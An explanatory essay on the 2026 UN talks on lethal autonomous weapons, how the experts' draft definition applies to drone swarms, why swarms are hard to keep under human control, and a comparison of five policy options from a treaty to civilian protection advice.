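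In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to write the elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the text understated the group's progress, but judged it good enough to start negotiations.

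More states backed negotiations on autonomous weapons than backed binding rules. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October that year. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The resolution called for talks on "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes some of those 98 states as only open to negotiating.

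The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November for a review conference that would decide what came next. A Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the main parts in square brackets to mark them as disputed. During Friday night, the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still contained a commitment to "negotiate" and a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the final wording is consistent with this account.

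The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and to decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland's foreign ministry and the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have a text that every member accepted and two years to improve it, but the United States or Russia can still veto a binding version.

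Supporters of a treaty, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, argue that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria adds that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that existing law covers these weapons and that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

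The UN's findings on short-range drones in Ukraine weaken both Russia's argument and the treaty supporters' emphasis on human control, because neither existing law nor human control has been enough to protect civilians there.

### What the September text means for swarms

Paragraph 25 of the experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Because the combination can include several weapons, a whole swarm can count as a single system.

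An earlier draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had tighter wording, requiring the parts to be "functionally integrated". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, maintained that the new phrase means the same thing. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) casts doubt on this, because parts can operate together without anyone having designed them as one weapon. In a network, one sensor may find the target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and whichever weapon is nearest may attack. These roles can change from minute to minute, so it is not always possible to list the system's parts in advance.

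The text does not cover a civilian search swarm that carries no weapon. If an army connects the swarm to an armed drone and lets it supply targets, the search drones may become components of a weapon, and countries bound by Article 36 may have to review them as well. That review would cover a change of use after the sale, which a check at the point of sale would miss.

The text excludes some systems whose targets people have chosen. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation, rather than a category within which the software picks. An order to attack six particular lorries in a yard would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, even if the drones divide the lorries among themselves, while an order to attack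 any armoured vehicle within a certain area would fall inside it. On that reading, the drone that chose an engineering vehicle on a Swedish test range in January 2026 would count as autonomous, provided it could kill someone.

In den Bosch also said that the test is what a system can do, not its purpose or main function. A swarm that can search for any armoured vehicle can usually also accept a list of six specific vehicles, and it is unclear whether the definition covers such a swarm all the time or only when it is searching. If coverage depends on the order the swarm receives, an inspector could not determine it by examining the drones.

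Interceptor drones are another uncertain case. The text does not seem to cover a group of them that hits only other drones, because this would not normally cause loss of life. If the same software could attack a crewed helicopter, the group might be covered under the capability test.

### Why a group is harder to control than one machine

An operator who sends one drone at one lorry knows which drone will hit it and can often call the drone back. If six drones divide six lorries among themselves, there are 720 ways to pair them, and the drones may change the pairings several times as some crash or lose contact. The operator can't follow all this, but may not need to if a person has checked every lorry, since it then hardly matters which drone hits which lorry.

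Attackers must cancel an attack once they realise that the target is civilian, but they may be unable to do so if they lose contact with the drones. If a bus pulls into the yard, the operator has to find out which drones are heading for that corner and get an order to them. If two of those drones were receiving messages through a third that has just crashed, the order may not reach them.

Harm can also add up without any single drone detecting it. Each drone's software might approve a strike that it estimates would endanger one bystander, but the danger is much greater if four drones explode around the same shelter. The law requires commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of the attack as a whole, which separate calculations on each drone would not do.

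Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. One drone might mislabel a clinic as a command post, a second pass the label on, and a third attack. Each may have worked as its designers intended. The commander is still responsible for launching a swarm without understanding how it might behave. But an investigator would need records from all three drones to establish what happened, and the attack would have destroyed at least one of the drones.

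Several proposed safeguards are easier to apply to a single machine than to a swarm. In September Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to keep two measures in their draft: only a human should be able to change the system's targets and mission parameters, and people should be able to deactivate it. But a swarm is useful largely because it can change its own plan. Drones that pass a failed member's target to a neighbour have arguably only reassigned a task, while drones that lose contact and start searching the next street have probably changed the mission. Any rule would have to define the mission precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

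Governments disagree on how precise human control should be. Turkey told the experts that human control need not mean constant, direct control at every phase, and that software may act within limits a person has already authorised. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. In a separate automatic United Nations transcript, another delegation argued that the essential question is who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon carries out that decision.

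The last view works well for fixed targets such as a radar station, but less well for vehicles on a shared road, where a choice that was right at launch may be wrong ten minutes later. Approving each attack separately gives more protection, but one operator cannot do it carefully for dozens of drones. A workable rule would probably let people approve targets as a group where civilians are absent, and require them to check each target separately where civilians are likely to be present. It would also limit the area and duration of the attack and make the drones stop attacking when they lose contact, though armies facing heavy jamming would resist that last condition.

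### Five options compared

Some proposals outside the UN talks deal with the buyer or seller of a drone, and others with the people it flies over. The entries on affected cases are judgements about what each measure could plausibly have changed.

| Option | Whom it binds | Cases it might have affected | Cost in civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with prohibitions | States that join, and their companies and soldiers through national law | Swarms that choose their own targets, but not FPV drones flown by pilots | Low, unless the definition reaches unarmed swarms |
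| Licences for large fleets | Companies and agencies that operate them | A rescue fleet that police start using for surveillance, but few wartime conversions | Paperwork and delay for farms, deliveries and light shows |
| Tracing of parts | Makers and sellers | The Islamic State's bulk orders and some cartel purchases | Higher prices and less privacy for hobbyists |
| Stronger counter-drone defences | Mainly the police and armies that use them, through limits on their powers | Cartel bombings, prison smuggling and attacks near front lines | Interference with lawful flights |
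| Civilian protection | Nobody by law; aid organisations would adopt it | Attacks on civilians in places such as Kherson | Almost none |

#### A treaty

A treaty can help even when armed groups ignore it, because it also binds the governments and companies from which they get their technology and gives prosecutors a common offence to charge. The most common objection is that armed groups ignore law, and the Islamic State certainly would have. But some groups want recognition and will accept limits to get it. Dozens have signed pledges against anti-personnel mines through Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation.

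Critics also point out that a treaty has little effect if the main military powers stay out. Supporters can answer that the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the UN convention and without the United States or Russia, still led many countries to destroy their stocks. Løvold wants states to take the same route with autonomous weapons. But that precedent weakened in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons would come under the same pressure if its members thought swarms gave an enemy a decisive advantage.

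A treaty on autonomy would also not have protected most of the civilians hit by drones in Ukraine, since pilots steered many of those drones to their targets. The treaty's supporters are trying to set rules for autonomous weapons before armies come to depend on them. That is a good reason to negotiate now, but the drones already in use still need attention.

#### Licences for large fleets

A licence could require an operator to state what its fleet is for, who may control it and what it may carry, and to apply again if any of this changes. Aviation regulators already collect some of this information for safety reasons. The main advantage is that a police department would have to apply again before using a rescue fleet against a demonstration.

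Armed groups do not apply for licences, and the combat swarms reported so far are small, so opponents can argue that the burden of licensing would fall on farmers. Licensing is a poor defence against the conversion of civilian drones into weapons, but it suits institutions that change how they use drones they already own. A threshold based on use as well as size would spare most farms. For example, four sprayers over a field could be exempt, while four police drones that track people together could need approval.

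#### Tracing parts

A tracing rule would require makers to mark important parts and sellers to keep records. Investigators could then more easily trace a captured drone to its seller, as Conflict Armament Research did in Iraq and Syria. The rule could also require sellers to report suspicious orders. The European Union already requires sellers of certain chemicals used in home-made explosives to report such orders within 24 hours. A reporting duty might have exposed the Islamic State buyer who repeated one order twelve times in a day.

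People can evade tracing by removing a mark or buying second-hand, and tracing usually begins after an attack. It can't find every buyer, but it is still useful for finding a dealer who repeatedly supplies a group. Marking only autopilots, radios and large motors would keep costs down, though hobbyists who build their own drones would lose some privacy.

#### Counter-drone defences

American police leaders want more power to stop drones because, until recently, federal laws against damaging aircraft and jamming radio signals prevented most local forces from doing so. In December 2025 Congress extended counter-drone powers to state and local police who complete federal training. Defences are attractive because they work even against people who ignore the rules.

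Counter-drone defences can also spread coercive powers. A jammer that protects a stadium can also interfere with a news crew's drone at a protest. Interceptor drones are built to hit things, and a force that buys them may later use them on other targets. Supporters can reply that people under attack need protection now and that the law can limit the powers to certain places and times. Those limits will do little unless the force publishes a record of each use and an outside body can check it. China's regulation restricts who may own counter-drone equipment, which keeps jammers out of private hands but does not restrain the police.

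Some defences avoid the problem altogether. Nets over roads in Kherson protect drivers without giving anyone the power to track or stop other people.

#### Protecting civilians

Greenwood proposes that aid organisations constantly monitor drone threats and review their protection plans, and that they give civilians practical advice on survival. Greenwood considers yearly or even twice-yearly reviews too slow because sudden technical changes have several times made sound advice dangerous. For example, a device that detects radio signals gives no warning of a drone controlled through a cable.

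Many organisations avoid giving advice because they fear getting it wrong. Greenwood accepts that bad advice can kill but argues that they should still advise people, since those living under the drones say they need much more expert guidance than they get. Greenwood's remedy is to employ technical specialists rather than give the work to an intern or a busy colleague.

This approach leaves the attackers free to continue and puts part of the burden of staying safe on their potential victims. It also costs money that aid organisations may not have. Its results would be hard to measure, because nobody counts the attacks that people avoid. But it does not need consent from Russia, a cartel or a drone maker, and an aid organisation could begin before the experts return to Geneva in 2027.
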